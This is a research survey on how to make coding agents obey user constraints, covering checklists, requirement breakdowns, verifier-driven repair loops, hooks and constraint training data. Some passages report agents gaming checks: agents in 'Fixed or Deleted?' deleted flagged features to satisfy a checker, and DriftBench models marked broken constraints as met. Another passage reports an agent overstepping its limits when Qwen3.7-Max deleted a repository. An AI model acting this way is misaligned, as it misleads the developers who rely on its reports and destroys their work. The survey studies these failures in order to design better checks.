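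Some items on a list affect the code much more than others. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a list of 16 sections reduced the average length of GPT-4.1-mini's programs from 1,041 characters to 454 across 40 tasks. When the researchers removed one category of rules at a time, the code grew by 153 characters without the three sections on output format and shrank by 5 without the four on working process and budget. Code length is a narrow outcome, but the test suggests that rules about the finished code are more useful than rules about how to work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which only explicit prohibitions helped as standalone rules, and randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected.

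Lists can also cause problems. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules and compared their work with runs without it. The checkers found none of the bugs they were looking for with or without the file, so the rules had nothing to improve. But the share of hidden tests passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9% with the file. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which went from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required identifiers that prevent duplicate requests, which conflicted with another that required agents to do exactly what the task asked. The other three agents put the task first. The hidden tests reflected the researcher's own reading of the conflict, so it's debatable whether Codex disobeyed or just chose the identifier rule.

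The evidence on item order comes from general text rather than code. *Order Matters* (2025) found that models follow a set of constraints better when the hardest ones come first, although constraints on content and how a text begins or ends showed the opposite trend. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a study of automatically written bid documents, describes a note that named a forbidden term five times. The model then wrote sentences saying the forbidden thing wasn't needed, which put the term back into the text. Rewording the prohibition never worked, but changing what the instruction asked for did. A list of bans in a coding prompt might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

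### Lists that the model writes first

Most tests of model-written lists for code concern security, where the user usually hasn't stated a constraint and the model has to work out what could go wrong. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), models wrote hints about likely vulnerabilities and then coded with those hints in the prompt. A program then scanned the code for known weaknesses. The hints reduced insecure code by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o, while results for smaller models ranged from modest gains to slight losses.

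The quality of the hints mattered more than their presence. Good hints named the weakness, explained how it could arise in the task and described how to avoid it. They improved results by a further 9.6% over poor ones. This suggests that "use pathlib" may be a weaker checklist item than "list the folder with Path.iterdir() and open each file with Path.open()". *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* also recommends concrete steps for constraints that go against a model's defaults, but didn't test that advice.

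Prompting an agent with a list of constraints can make its code less likely to work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 tasks from real software projects in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. Even the agent that solved the most tasks, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced functionally correct code 57% of the time but secure code only 11.8% of the time. The researchers then either had agents identify the likely weaknesses before coding or told them which weakness to avoid. Both approaches improved security but lowered functional correctness by 7 points, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such hints don't solve the problem. Since even the correct hint wasn't enough, the agents' difficulty went beyond knowing what to put on the list. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* also reports that agents often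 recognise a security risk and then fail to act on it.

Results for broader documents are mixed. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did better on all three benchmarks when it first turned the request into a requirements document, even without answers from the user. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which automatically generated instruction files didn't improve agents' task success and human-written ones helped only slightly. The results may differ because a requirements document is specific to the task, while an instruction file covers the whole project.

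### Asking the model to check afterwards

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting coding agents to check their own work. They measured task success rather than constraint compliance, using seven models on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Their prompts contained general instructions to check the work, without a checklist of constraints.

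An instruction at the start to run the program, inspect the output and fix any defects had a small effect. It raised success by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified when placed in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions. When placed in the user's message, it raised success by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified. The instruction could also backfire. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test, removed a component it needed and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction.

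Asking the agent to inspect its changes when it tried to finish added 0.7 and 0.5 points. Rejecting the work and telling the agent to continue added 2.1 to 6.2 points on average, but cost roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as a normal run. Having a separate model review the work was usually more effective than rejecting it automatically, and much cheaper. This fits with DriftBench, where closing checklists ticked off constraints that had not been met.

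### Little effect or little room

A ceiling effect explains some of these disappointing results. A checklist cannot help much when a model already satisfies more than 99% of ordinary constraints, and GPT-5.4's pass@1 on HumanEval could rise by only a few points. Haiku's results suggest that structure can help a model that breaks more rules.

But it doesn't explain all of them. In the Tencent experiment, models broke one styling constraint in 81% of programs and another in 90%, yet changing the encoding made no detectable difference to constraints that go against the models' defaults. In *TellOnce*, agents violated half or more of the preferences, and showing them a shorter, more relevant list helped by less than 5 points. So the format of a list probably has little effect on strong models, even where there is room to improve. It is less certain whether a list works better than the same constraints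 scattered through a paragraph, because hardly anyone has tested that on code without also changing something else.

Checklists may also do little to close the gap between restating constraints and honoring them. A checklist makes constraints easier to see, which helps a model that has overlooked one, but the models in DriftBench broke constraints that they could already recite and had to list at the end of every answer.

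## Experiments with breaking requirements down before coding

When a model breaks requirements down before coding, it has to work out what each constraint means for the program, whereas a checklist keeps the constraints in the user's words. That extra work might help if models violate constraints they can recite because they don't know how those constraints should change their code.

The procedure has four steps. In the line-counting task, they would work like this on a compound constraint, "Do not use os for file paths, use pathlib instead":

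1. The model extracts the requirements, which separates the constraint from the task of counting lines.
2. It splits them into atomic items with one condition each. The compound constraint becomes a ban on os and a requirement to represent every path as a pathlib object.
3. It turns each item into a design decision or a formal condition. The program handles paths in three places, so the model decides to list the folder with Path.iterdir(), check the file ending with Path.suffix and open the file with Path.open().
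4. It writes the code with these decisions in its prompt.

The plan now names a pathlib call for each place where the model would otherwise use an older function. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* proposes splitting constraints of the form "do not use Y, use Z instead" in this way, but didn't test it. It may not help, because the models in the paper stated constraints correctly in their plans and then violated them in the code. A plan that only repeats the constraint may work no better than a checklist.

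A breakdown can also expose a misreading that a word-for-word restatement would hide. The model that parsed a URL with the banned urllib module may have read the ban as covering only web requests. If so, a list of the places where the program must avoid urllib would have revealed the misreading.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried having models plan before coding. In self-planning, the model first writes out numbered steps, and in structured chain of thought, it plans in terms of sequences, branches and loops. ArchCode derived explicit requirements from the problem description, and *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) credits it with improving qualities such as reliability. Researchers judged these methods mainly by pass@1, and more recent work does too. When *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025) removed the decomposition step from a system running DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, pass@1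 fell by 57%. Planning can help a model write a complex program that works, but passing a test doesn't show that the code kept a constraint.

### Turning requirements into formal conditions

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests CodeNOVA, a system that turns requirements into a formal specification, a logical description of what the program must do, before it writes any code. A formal verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests only try some inputs. The benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. Its constraints concern behavior and safety, such as leaving the rest of an array unchanged, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether models obey library bans or naming rules.

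CodeNOVA has the model list atomic constraints covering permitted inputs, outputs, changes to stored data and language-specific risks. The model then translates the list into the specification language, checks the result against the original requirement and the list, and revises it if something is missing. It repeats this review until it finds no more problems or reaches the round limit. The system then freezes the specification so that the model can't delete a condition to make the proof easier.

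For example, one Python function has to return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the specification directly, it covered only the true case, but with the extraction steps it covered both.

Qian and colleagues scored the specification and the code separately. For each problem, they listed by hand the conditions that the requirement implies. Coverage is the share of these conditions that follow logically from the model's specification. A condition on the input instead counts as covered only if the model's version is no stricter than the hand-written one, because a stricter one could exclude the difficult inputs. The code is valid if the verifier accepts it against the model's own specification. Joint success requires full coverage and valid code on the same problem.

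This experiment measured something like restating a constraint (coverage) and obeying it (validity), but expressing a requirement in logic is harder than repeating it.

To test the specification stage without the later repairs, the researchers limited CodeNOVA to one coding attempt and compared it with a model that wrote its specification directly. Each cell below gives the direct result, then the result with the extraction steps, both averaged over the four languages.

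| Model | Coverage (%) | Valid code (%) | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.4 / 68.0 | 55.5 / 50.0 | 29.3 / 32.3 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 76.0 / 79.3 | 80.5 / 70.3 | 51.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 66.5 / 77.1 | 63.5 / 61.5 | 35.5 / 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.6 / 86.1 | 84.5 / 80.5 | 59.8 / 60.5 |

Coverage rose for every model in every language, from 71.6% to 77.6% on average. But the rate of valid code fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, and joint success rose only slightly, from 44.1% to 45.6%. This increase is about 25 more successes in 1,600 attempts, which could be chance. (The paper's per-language counts put the starting figure for joint success at 43.9%.) Joint success rose in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and language and fell in the other six, with the largest fall for Kimi on Rust, from 57 problems to 43.

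The extraction steps reduced one kind of false assurance, in which the verifier accepts code against an incomplete specification, from about 27% of problems to 20%.

More complete specifications can be harder to satisfy. In one C problem, the function adds the number at location b to the number at location a. Claude's direct specification covered everything on the hand-written list, and the verifier accepted the code. With the extraction steps, the specification also required the number at b to stay the same. This condition fails if a and b are the same location, which nothing in the program ruled out, so the verifier couldn't prove it and the code no longer passed.

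Some of the gain in coverage may come from the wording of the prompts. For C, the direct prompt asked for a "minimal but useful" specification, while the prompt with the extraction steps asked for a complete one. Coverage rose by 12 points for C, compared with 2 to 5 for the other languages. The extraction steps and the review were also always used together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

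When the researchers added the repair stage, joint success rose to 49.1%. The results from the specification stage alone therefore give weak support for breaking requirements down. That stage made the models' statements of the requirements more complete but did not clearly produce more programs that met them.

### Bringing in the constraint after the code

Some developers instead ask for a working program first and add the constraint afterwards, so the model handles one demand at a time. Lin and colleagues compared this with putting everything in the first prompt, using the four quality requirements that Pereira later adopted. In the two-step version, the model first wrote code for the task alone, then a second prompt asked it to improve that code in one respect, such as readability. The experiment used six versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with ten wordings of each requirement.

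Each cell below gives the result for the first prompt and then for the later step. Like HumanEval, MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and it has 427 of them.

| Requirement | Quality measure on HumanEval | Quality result | Pass@1 on HumanEval (%) | Pass@1 on MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | Smells per ten lines (0.18 with no requirement) | 0.10 / 0.06 | 81.7 / 72.4 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
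| Readability | Warnings per ten lines (2.66 with no requirement) | 1.51 / 1.24 | 83.5 / 76.1 | 69.9 / 57.4 |
| Error handling | Error-handling statements per ten lines (0.03 with no requirement) | 1.12 / 0.86 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 58.0 / 61.0 |
| Performance | Running time in milliseconds (84.0 with no requirement) | 69.0 / 78.4 | 81.3 / 77.0 | 70.5 / 68.5 |

The later step left fewer code smells and readability warnings, but it also broke more programs. On MBPP, a later request to reduce code smells caused a functional regression of 25%, compared with 3% when the request was in the first prompt. Results also varied more across the ten wordings of that request, with a standard deviation in pass@1 of 12.1 points for the later step and 2.1 for the first prompt. For error handling and performance, the later step had no advantage in quality, although it produced more working programs on MBPP when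 the request was about error handling.

Some of the damage probably comes from the setup. In the paper's printed template, the second prompt contains the code but not the problem description. Unless the code's comments explained the task, the model had to guess which behavior to preserve. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may edit code more carefully.

Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) found a larger advantage for late instructions in *CodeAlignBench*. They showed 30 developers pairs of working solutions and asked them to write instructions for turning the worse solution in each pair into the better one. This produced a catalog of 228 instructions, such as "Avoid using recursion." Ten models then received an instruction either with the programming problem or in a follow-up that included an existing solution.

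Models followed the instruction more often when it came as a follow-up in all three languages, with median gains of 18 percentage points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. Stronger models also benefited, with GPT-5 going from 65% to 93% in Java and GPT-4o from 51% to 83% in Python. These scores measure only whether the code followed the instruction, so a program could lose its original functionality and still count as a success.

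The comparison isn't quite fair to the first prompt. The verifier was given both the old and new code when it checked a follow-up, but only the new code in other checks. Having both versions makes it easier to tell whether a model has removed unnecessary comments, and may lead the verifier to give credit for any visible improvement. The verifier was Claude Sonnet 4, and its verdicts differed from those of human raters on 4 of 30 checks.

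Still, both experiments suggest that models follow many style constraints better when each one is requested as a separate edit. Neither experiment had the models restate the constraints, so the improvement may come from constraints they would otherwise have overlooked. Developers who work this way should keep the problem description in the prompt and rerun the tests after each edit.

### How developers already do it

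Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners from 14 companies for *From Requirements to Code* between November 2024 and February 2025. Several had given a model their requirements as written and thrown away the resulting code. One had asked a model to write a command interface for a multimeter directly from a requirements catalog and never got anything ready to use.

The practitioners broke each requirement down into programming tasks. They decided which functions to call or how to connect to the database, and then gave the model one task at a time. They also added constraints to the prompt at this stage. Ten participants said they specified the programming language or libraries, and four mentioned company rules on infrastructure. One participant wrote technical specifications for each requirement and turned individual points, such as how the program should handle invalid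 input, into prompts.

Three participants suggested that the model could break the requirements down into a list of to-dos, which the developer would edit before the model implemented each item. Another pointed out that developers hardly need the AI if they have to think through every little thing themselves to write the prompt.

Ullrich and colleagues show that breaking requirements down is normal practice and that practitioners believe it helps, but interviews can't give an effect size. Nobody compared the same tasks with and without a breakdown. The participants came from the researchers' own network and judged the code by whether they could use it in their projects, rather than by checking it against each constraint.

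Pereira's longer prompts come closer to testing a breakdown made by someone other than the model. They reduced readability warnings but did not reliably improve pass@1.

### Requirements lost in the plan

The main danger of planning is that the model may drop or change a requirement before it starts coding. If the coding step receives only the plan, it can't recover the original requirement, so the code may follow the plan and still break the user's constraint.

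CodeNOVA's results show that a check against the plan can easily miss this. Without the extraction steps, Kimi produced 91 valid Rust programs, but only 57 of them had a specification that covered the whole requirement. The other 34 passed a check that omitted part of the requirement. Later repairs can't fix the omission because they work from the same specification. For DeepSeek on C, repairs raised the number of valid programs from 34 to 60, but joint successes rose only from 8 to 11.

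Without the extraction or repair stages, models given the researchers' hand-written specifications produced programs that the verifier accepted 86.9% of the time on average. Those specifications cover the full requirement, so every accepted program counts as a joint success. This rate is almost double the 44.1% that the same models achieved with specifications they wrote directly. Part of the difference arises because the hand-written specifications also settled details that the short requirements left open, rather than from the models' mistakes.

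CodeNOVA's coding prompts included the original requirement as well as the specification, so the model could still implement a condition that the specification had left out, although the verifier wouldn't check it. Joint success may therefore undercount programs that do what the user asked.

The design documents in the Tencent experiment suggested that a strong model may lose little when it has only six constraints to carry over. Keeping the user's wording next to the plan is still safer. In Lin and colleagues' two-step version, the prompt that asked for an edit left out the task itself, and more programs stopped working.

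A developer can also review the plan before the model writes code. *VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes splitting a request into tasks and having the model write a contract for each one, with conditions on its inputs and outputs. The developer checks the contracts, and the model then writes code that has to satisfy them. In the paper's one example, GPT-5.2 Instant first wrote a Java cash machine program that let anyone create an account with a negative balance. After writing contracts, the model added a check that rejected such accounts. The user had never stated this constraint, so the example is about finding unstated requirements rather than obeying stated ones. Wang didn't measure the effect on other programs.

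Reviewing a plan can still miss errors. Wang reports verifying all the contracts by hand, but one input condition in the published table looks wrong. It tests the balance stored in the new account, which Java sets to zero before the account's setup code runs, instead of the balance the caller supplied. The condition is therefore always true, even when the caller supplies a negative balance. The model wrote the correct check anyway, perhaps because an output condition covered the same point.

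## Experiments that return detected violations to the model

Checklists and plans only describe what the code should do. A model that writes `os.listdir` by default may fail to detect the violation, even when its plan clearly names the pathlib call. The violation report in a repair loop adds information about what the code actually does.

The repair-loop experiments score only the code, so they can't show how many of the repaired violations involved constraints that the model could have restated. Reporting a violation to the model may help whether the model misread the constraint or restated it correctly and then broke it.

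### The steps of a repair loop

The basic algorithm is short. N is the maximum number of repair rounds.

```
write code for the task and its constraints
repeat:
    run the verifier on every constraint
    if it finds no violations: accept the code and stop
    if N repair rounds have passed: stop and list the remaining violations
    give the model the task, the old code and the violations
    replace the old code with the model's new version
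```

In the line-counting example, the verifier finds that the code breaks the pathlib constraint in three places. The model receives its old code with a report that names `os.listdir`, `os.path.join` and `open`, and rewrites the function. The verifier then checks all five constraints again, because the new version might use pathlib correctly but add a helper function without a docstring. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) warn in *Position* that an edit made to satisfy one specification can break another.

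The loop accepts code only after it passes the verifier's checks, even if the model replies that it has fixed the problem.

### Outside feedback and self-criticism

A model can also look for violations itself. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticised its own output and revised it over several rounds, with some success. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* cites two less encouraging findings from 2024. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback often fails to improve the output and can make it worse, and Huang and colleagues reported that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without an external signal. The models in these studies are old, and much of the research concerned reasoning problems rather than code. But the newer models in DriftBench also marked constraints as met when they had broken them.

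*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) compared coding agents that repaired rule violations on their own with agents that received an outside checker's findings. Every model did better with the findings. Among agents working alone, the largest model repaired no more than the mid-size one, and size didn't predict how well an agent reviewed its own changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* suggests that models differ more in how well they discover the rules than in how well they repair violations. If so, the checker may have helped partly by telling agents about rules they didn't know. A model that can already recite the rule wouldn't get that part of the benefit.

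An agent can also satisfy a checker by deleting the flagged feature. Working alone, the largest model did this most often. A verifier that only searches for violations would accept the result, so *Fixed or Deleted?* recommends reporting deletions separately and treating the removal of a flagged file as a new violation. The same loophole matters when a verifier supplies the reward in training. In Rust and C++, some agents without a compiler wrote repairs that met the repair goal but didn't build. Returning compiler errors along with the violations would reveal these failures.

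### Four repair rounds on MultiCodeIF

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* introduces the MultiCodeIF benchmark and reports compliance for each repair round. When a program failed, the model received the original request, its previous code and the constraint it had broken, and was told to write new code. The prompt printed in the paper has no field for a line number or an explanation of what was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each had up to four repair rounds.

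The table shows the all-constraints rate after each round, and the share of the programs still failing that the round fixed.

| Repair rounds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compliant (%) | Failures fixed in this round (%) | GPT-4o, compliant (%) | Failures fixed in this round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | – | 62.1 | – |
| 1 | 71.2 | 22 | 70.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 18 | 74.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 25 | 77.6 | 13 |
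| 4 | 83.4 | 6 | 78.6 | 4 |

After four rounds, Claude had fixed 55% of the programs that failed at first, and GPT-4o had fixed 44%. Both models nearly stopped improving in the fourth round, but Claude's third round fixed a larger share of the remaining failures than its first. (The paper says that the gap between the models narrows by the end. Its own figures show the gap growing from 0.9 to 4.8 points.)

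The loop took fairly few model calls. If each program left the loop as soon as it passed, the models averaged between 2.1 and 2.2 calls per task, including the first attempt. The first repair round took about 4.5 calls for each additional compliant program. The fourth took about 16 for Claude and 22 for GPT-4o, so a limit of three rounds would have kept nearly all the benefit.

It's less clear how much of the improvement was real. The verifier that guided the repairs also scored the results, and for 11 of the 27 types of constraint it was another language model, GPT-4-Turbo. Each new version gives GPT-4-Turbo another chance to pass a non-compliant program by mistake, and the loop stops once a program passes. If GPT-4-Turbo wrongly passed 5% of the non-compliant programs it saw, four rounds would pass about 19% of Claude's failing programs and raise its score by about 7 points, even if Claude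 never repaired anything. A separate verifier, used only for the final score, would have caught such mistakes.

Some programs may also have passed because the model had another try, regardless of the feedback. The experiment has no control in which the model starts again without feedback. It also runs no functional tests, so a repaired program could satisfy its constraint but no longer work correctly.

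The starting rates of 63.0% and 62.1% equal the models' averages on tasks with a single constraint, so the repair experiment probably used those tasks, where fixing one constraint can't break another. A feedback loop may work less well with several constraints. In one example from the paper, a model broke both an algorithm requirement and a naming requirement. After feedback, it partly fixed the names but still got the algorithm wrong. Both models are well over a year old, and newer ones may use feedback better.

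### The same contract before coding and after a failure

*Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026) gave models the same number of repair attempts with either vague or detailed feedback, which separates the effect of the feedback from that of trying again. The programs were in Strudel, a language for making music in a web browser. The requirements covered tempo and the timing, pitch range and number of notes. These describe what the program should output, so they aren't constraints in the sense used elsewhere in this report, and the results are only indirect evidence about library bans or naming rules.

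Ding's system, StruSpec, turns the requirements into a contract, a structured list that a program can check. It then runs the code and compares the resulting notes with the contract. In one example, the user wanted a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, Strudel's basic unit of time. The code ran without errors, but `late(1/8)` shifted every kick by an eighth of a cycle. StruSpec's report gave the broken requirement, the time of a misplaced kick, the nearest permitted times and the piece of code responsible. It also listed the requirements that the program already met, since a repair had to preserve them.

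Ding's main repair test used 600 failing programs and allowed up to three attempts at each. GLM-5.2 repaired 5.2% of them when given a general message that the program had failed, and 16.0% when given the detailed report. DeepSeek V4 Pro's repair rate rose from 4.3% to 19.2%.

Most programs stayed broken even with the better feedback, partly because the contracts for 142 of the programs referred to tracks that the programs didn't have, so the verifier stopped before it could identify a violation. With these programs excluded, GLM's repair rate with detailed reports would have been 21%.

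Ding then collected 192 new requests whose contracts used matching track names. With up to eight attempts, GLM repaired 17 programs with detailed reports and none with general messages, while DeepSeek repaired 12 with detailed reports and 1 with general messages. But in 125 of the 192 cases, the first program had the wrong output format or couldn't be fully evaluated, so the verifier had no specific violation to return. GLM's rewrites also broke a previously met requirement 43 times with detailed reports and 69 times with general messages, so the loop has to recheck every requirement after each rewrite.

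The contract was much less useful when given in advance. Four models each answered 200 requests three times under each of three conditions. With the request alone, 23.17% of first attempts met every requirement. Adding a correct contract to the prompt lowered this to 18.67%, and adding a contract that a model had extracted from the request lowered it to 17.54%. Only 7.67% of the extracted contracts matched the correct ones in meaning, but poor extraction can't explain most of the drop, because the correct contract also lowered the rate.

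The results behind this average varied widely by model and requirement. GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.8 points with the correct contract, while GLM-5.2 hardly changed. The contract raised compliance with the timing requirements by 8.8 points and with the pitch requirements by 4.1, but compliance with the tempo requirement fell by 15.6. The contract gives the tempo in quarter notes per minute, whereas Strudel works in cycles, so models may have made mistakes converting between them.

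### Why a report can help where a reminder doesn't

Ding suggests that the two uses of the contract give the model different information. The requests in the advance test already stated every requirement, so the contract only repeated them in a second form that the model had to reconcile with the first. After a failure, the report describes what the program did and how this differed from the requirement, which the request couldn't have included. Ding proposed this after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

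It would also explain why models violate constraints they can restate. Repeating "use pathlib" gives no new information to a model that can already recite it. The model may not have detected that its own code calls `os.listdir`, and the verifier supplies that fact.

Information given in advance can help when it adds detail missing from the request. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) showed models security tests before they wrote any code. The share of programs that were both functional and secure on hidden tests rose in seven of nine combinations of benchmark and model and fell in two. The average change was +19.3 points. This result is compatible with Ding's, because tests contain concrete examples of safe and unsafe behavior that a short request usually lacks.

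Novelty is not the only factor, however. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, the same short, generic security reminder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct's score from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 22.2% to 11.1%.

It is also unclear which parts of a violation report matter. Ding varied two of them on 600 programs with deliberately inserted faults, giving the model one attempt at each. The model repaired 85.0% of the programs when the report included neither the offending note nor its location in the code, and 84.2% when it included both. These were simple faults, and a location may be more useful in a large program, but stating the broken requirement and how the code departs from it may be enough for many repairs.

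For faults like these, the loop often doesn't need a model. In another test, StruSpec first tried fixed repair rules, such as replacing a wrong tempo or removing a simple delay, and called a model only if they failed. This repaired 91.2% of 1,200 programs, compared with 85.4% for the model alone. It took 318 model calls instead of 1,493 and produced 67% fewer output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But 936 of the programs contained inserted faults, all of which the fixed rules could repair. On the 126 failures from expert requests, the combination did slightly worse than the model alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Many linters can correct simple violations automatically, so developers enforcing coding constraints could also try those corrections first and call a model only if they fail.

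### Repairs until a proof succeeds

CodeNOVA's second stage is a repair loop driven by its formal verifier. When a proof fails, the model turns the verifier's messages into a plan with several subgoals. It then writes a limited number of new versions, all from the same starting code. The first addresses all the subgoals, later ones focus on single subgoals, and one may try a different implementation. The loop stops at the first version the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the next round starts from the last version it checked.

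One Java task was to find the smallest element in an array. The verifier couldn't prove that the value stored as the minimum occurred in the array, so Claude Sonnet 5 repaired the program by adding a variable for the position of the minimum, which made the proof possible. Other repairs were simpler. For example, one C program failed only because it didn't include a standard header file.

Qian and colleagues used the same specification and first program with and without repair, so differences between the paired runs come from the repair stage. Each row below covers 1,600 attempts.

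| Specification | Accepted by the verifier, before and after repair | Accepted and covering the full requirement, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 1,136 / 1,284 | 703 / 749 |
| Written after extracting the requirements | 1,049 / 1,211 | 730 / 786 |

With the extraction steps, the loop got 162 failing programs to satisfy their specifications, but only 56 met the full requirement. The other 106 had specifications that omitted part of the requirement, which the loop can't correct because it can't change the specification.

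The effect of repair varied a lot between models and languages. It raised the number of accepted C programs from 39 to 66 for Qwen3.6-plus, but fixed none of Kimi-K2.7-Code's 40 failed Rust programs. As with MultiCodeIF, the runs with repair had more attempts than those without, so the gain reflects both the verifier's messages and the extra attempts.

### Hooks and gates in coding agents

Developers can build a repair loop into a coding agent with hooks. *YUL* (2026) describes these as commands that run at fixed points in the agent's work, whether or not the model chooses to run them. A hook might run a linter after each edit. If a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message in place of the action's result and can try again. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), OpenHands can block an agent from finishing or require linting, and Codex, Claude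 Code, Cursor and Windsurf also offer hooks.

Mitchell and Shaaban used Claude Code's hooks in a small prototype for TypeScript. In their example, a model has added the order statuses "shipped" and "cancelled" to a shop program but handled each in only some of the places that need it. The prototype adds a line that makes the compiler reject any incomplete list of cases, and the agent then fixes the omissions. They describe the results as promising but don't measure how often this works.

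Checks of this kind produced the further drop of about 15 points in violations in *TellOnce*. The system can block an action before it happens, comment on it afterwards, or request a revision before the agent delivers its answer. *TellOnce* combines all violations from one reply into a single revision request and caps the number of repairs, which limits extra calls.

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) also proposes grouping violations, so that a dozen take one repair round instead of twelve. Each report includes the offending code and the rule, because the model may no longer have the rule in its context when repairs begin. If the number of violations doesn't fall for three consecutive rounds, the loop stops and a person takes over. This limit would also catch conflicting constraints, such as the CSS Modules and single-file requirements, where fixing one could keep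 breaking the other.

A few good checks may be enough. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four gates, fixed checks that approve or reject an agent's next action. The agents followed company-style policies and didn't write code. One gate, which checked whether a cancellation was allowed and rarely raised false alarms, accounted for most of the improvement in task success.

A loop without an outside verifier can take much longer. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent repeatedly compared a 717,000-line program with a fixed specification and corrected the deviations it found. It made 116 corrections in 17 cycles of 22 to 105 minutes each, or roughly 6 to 30 hours in total. The fourth cycle produced 21 corrections, more than any of the first three, so the agent had either overlooked these problems before or created some of them with its own edits.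 The number of corrections doesn't show how close the program came to full compliance.

### When the verifier is wrong

All of these loops depend on the verifier, and even a verifier with fixed rules makes mistakes. In the main Tencent experiment, the scorer first recorded 73 failures. A corrected rule removed 6, and a later audit traced another 20 to five bugs, which left 47. This means 36% of the recorded failures were false alarms.

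The scorer's bugs were ordinary. It searched the code for patterns, so a keyword in a comment could trigger it. It also confused variable names with module names, and its list of permitted standard libraries was incomplete.

The Tencent scorer only graded finished programs, so its false alarms distorted the results without changing any code. In a repair loop, the model would have to respond to them. Suppose the line counter already uses pathlib and contains the comment "replaces os.listdir". A verifier that searches for `os.listdir` reports a violation. The model may delete the comment, which wastes a round but does no harm. It may instead rewrite correct code and break it. Or it may find nothing to change, and the verifier will return the same false alarm until the loop runs out of rounds.

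False alarms also make up a growing share of the reports as the model fixes the real violations. If each round of a repair loop on the Tencent programs fixed half of the real violations and none of the false alarms, the share of false alarms would rise from 36% (26 of 73 reported violations) in the first round to 53% in the second, 69% in the third and 82% in the fourth. By then, most of the model's work would go into code that already complied. A developer who sees a loop stall should therefore check the verifier before looking for a fault in the model.

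*TellOnce* lets the agent appeal a verdict once per delivery if it can provide evidence. *Reason Less, Verify More* addresses a narrower problem, crashes in the gate itself, by letting the action through. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* excludes reviews by language models from the feedback loop because their verdicts can change from one run to the next, and the model would be trying to meet changing demands.

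Ding put more effort into testing the verifier. StruSpec can return "unknown" when it lacks the evidence for a verdict, and its checker returned the expected result in all 500 test cases. Before that, two reviewers had applied the written rules to 50 cases by hand, and the first pass matched on only 45. The other five exposed ambiguities in what the rules counted as a violation.

Missed violations are harder to find than false alarms, since nobody has a reason to look at code that passed. The Tencent audit reviewed all 67 failures that remained after the first correction but only 30 of the passes. Even if all 30 were right, as many as 10% of the passes could have been wrong. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* attributes the review to the author in one place and to four language models in another.

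If the checker in a loop misses a violation, the model gets no report of it and the defect stays in the finished work. The smallest model in *Fixed or Deleted?* was the most at risk because it treated the checker's findings as complete. Agents working alone were told to review the change broadly, while agents with the checker were told to fix its findings, so they had no findings to fix when it missed a rule. An agent that receives a list of violations should therefore still have the full set of constraints and an instruction to look for other violations.

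## Training experiments on constraint data

A repair loop corrects one program at a time, so the same model may write `os.listdir` again the next time somebody asks for a line counter. Training changes the model so that its first draft is more likely to comply.

Much of the evidence here comes from related problems, such as proving programs correct or keeping prose under a word limit. It shows how training on constraints works, but is only indirect evidence about library bans and naming rules.

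### Making the data

Constraint-annotated data consists of tasks that come with constraints and a way to check each one. A record for the line counter might look like this:

```
task:         return the number of lines in each text file in a folder
tests:        run the function on three folders with known line counts
constraints:  standard library only      check: list the imports
              pathlib for file paths     check: find calls to os, os.path and open
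              at most three branches     check: count them in the syntax tree
              snake_case names           check: linter
              a docstring per function   check: linter
answers:      programs that pass the tests and every check
```

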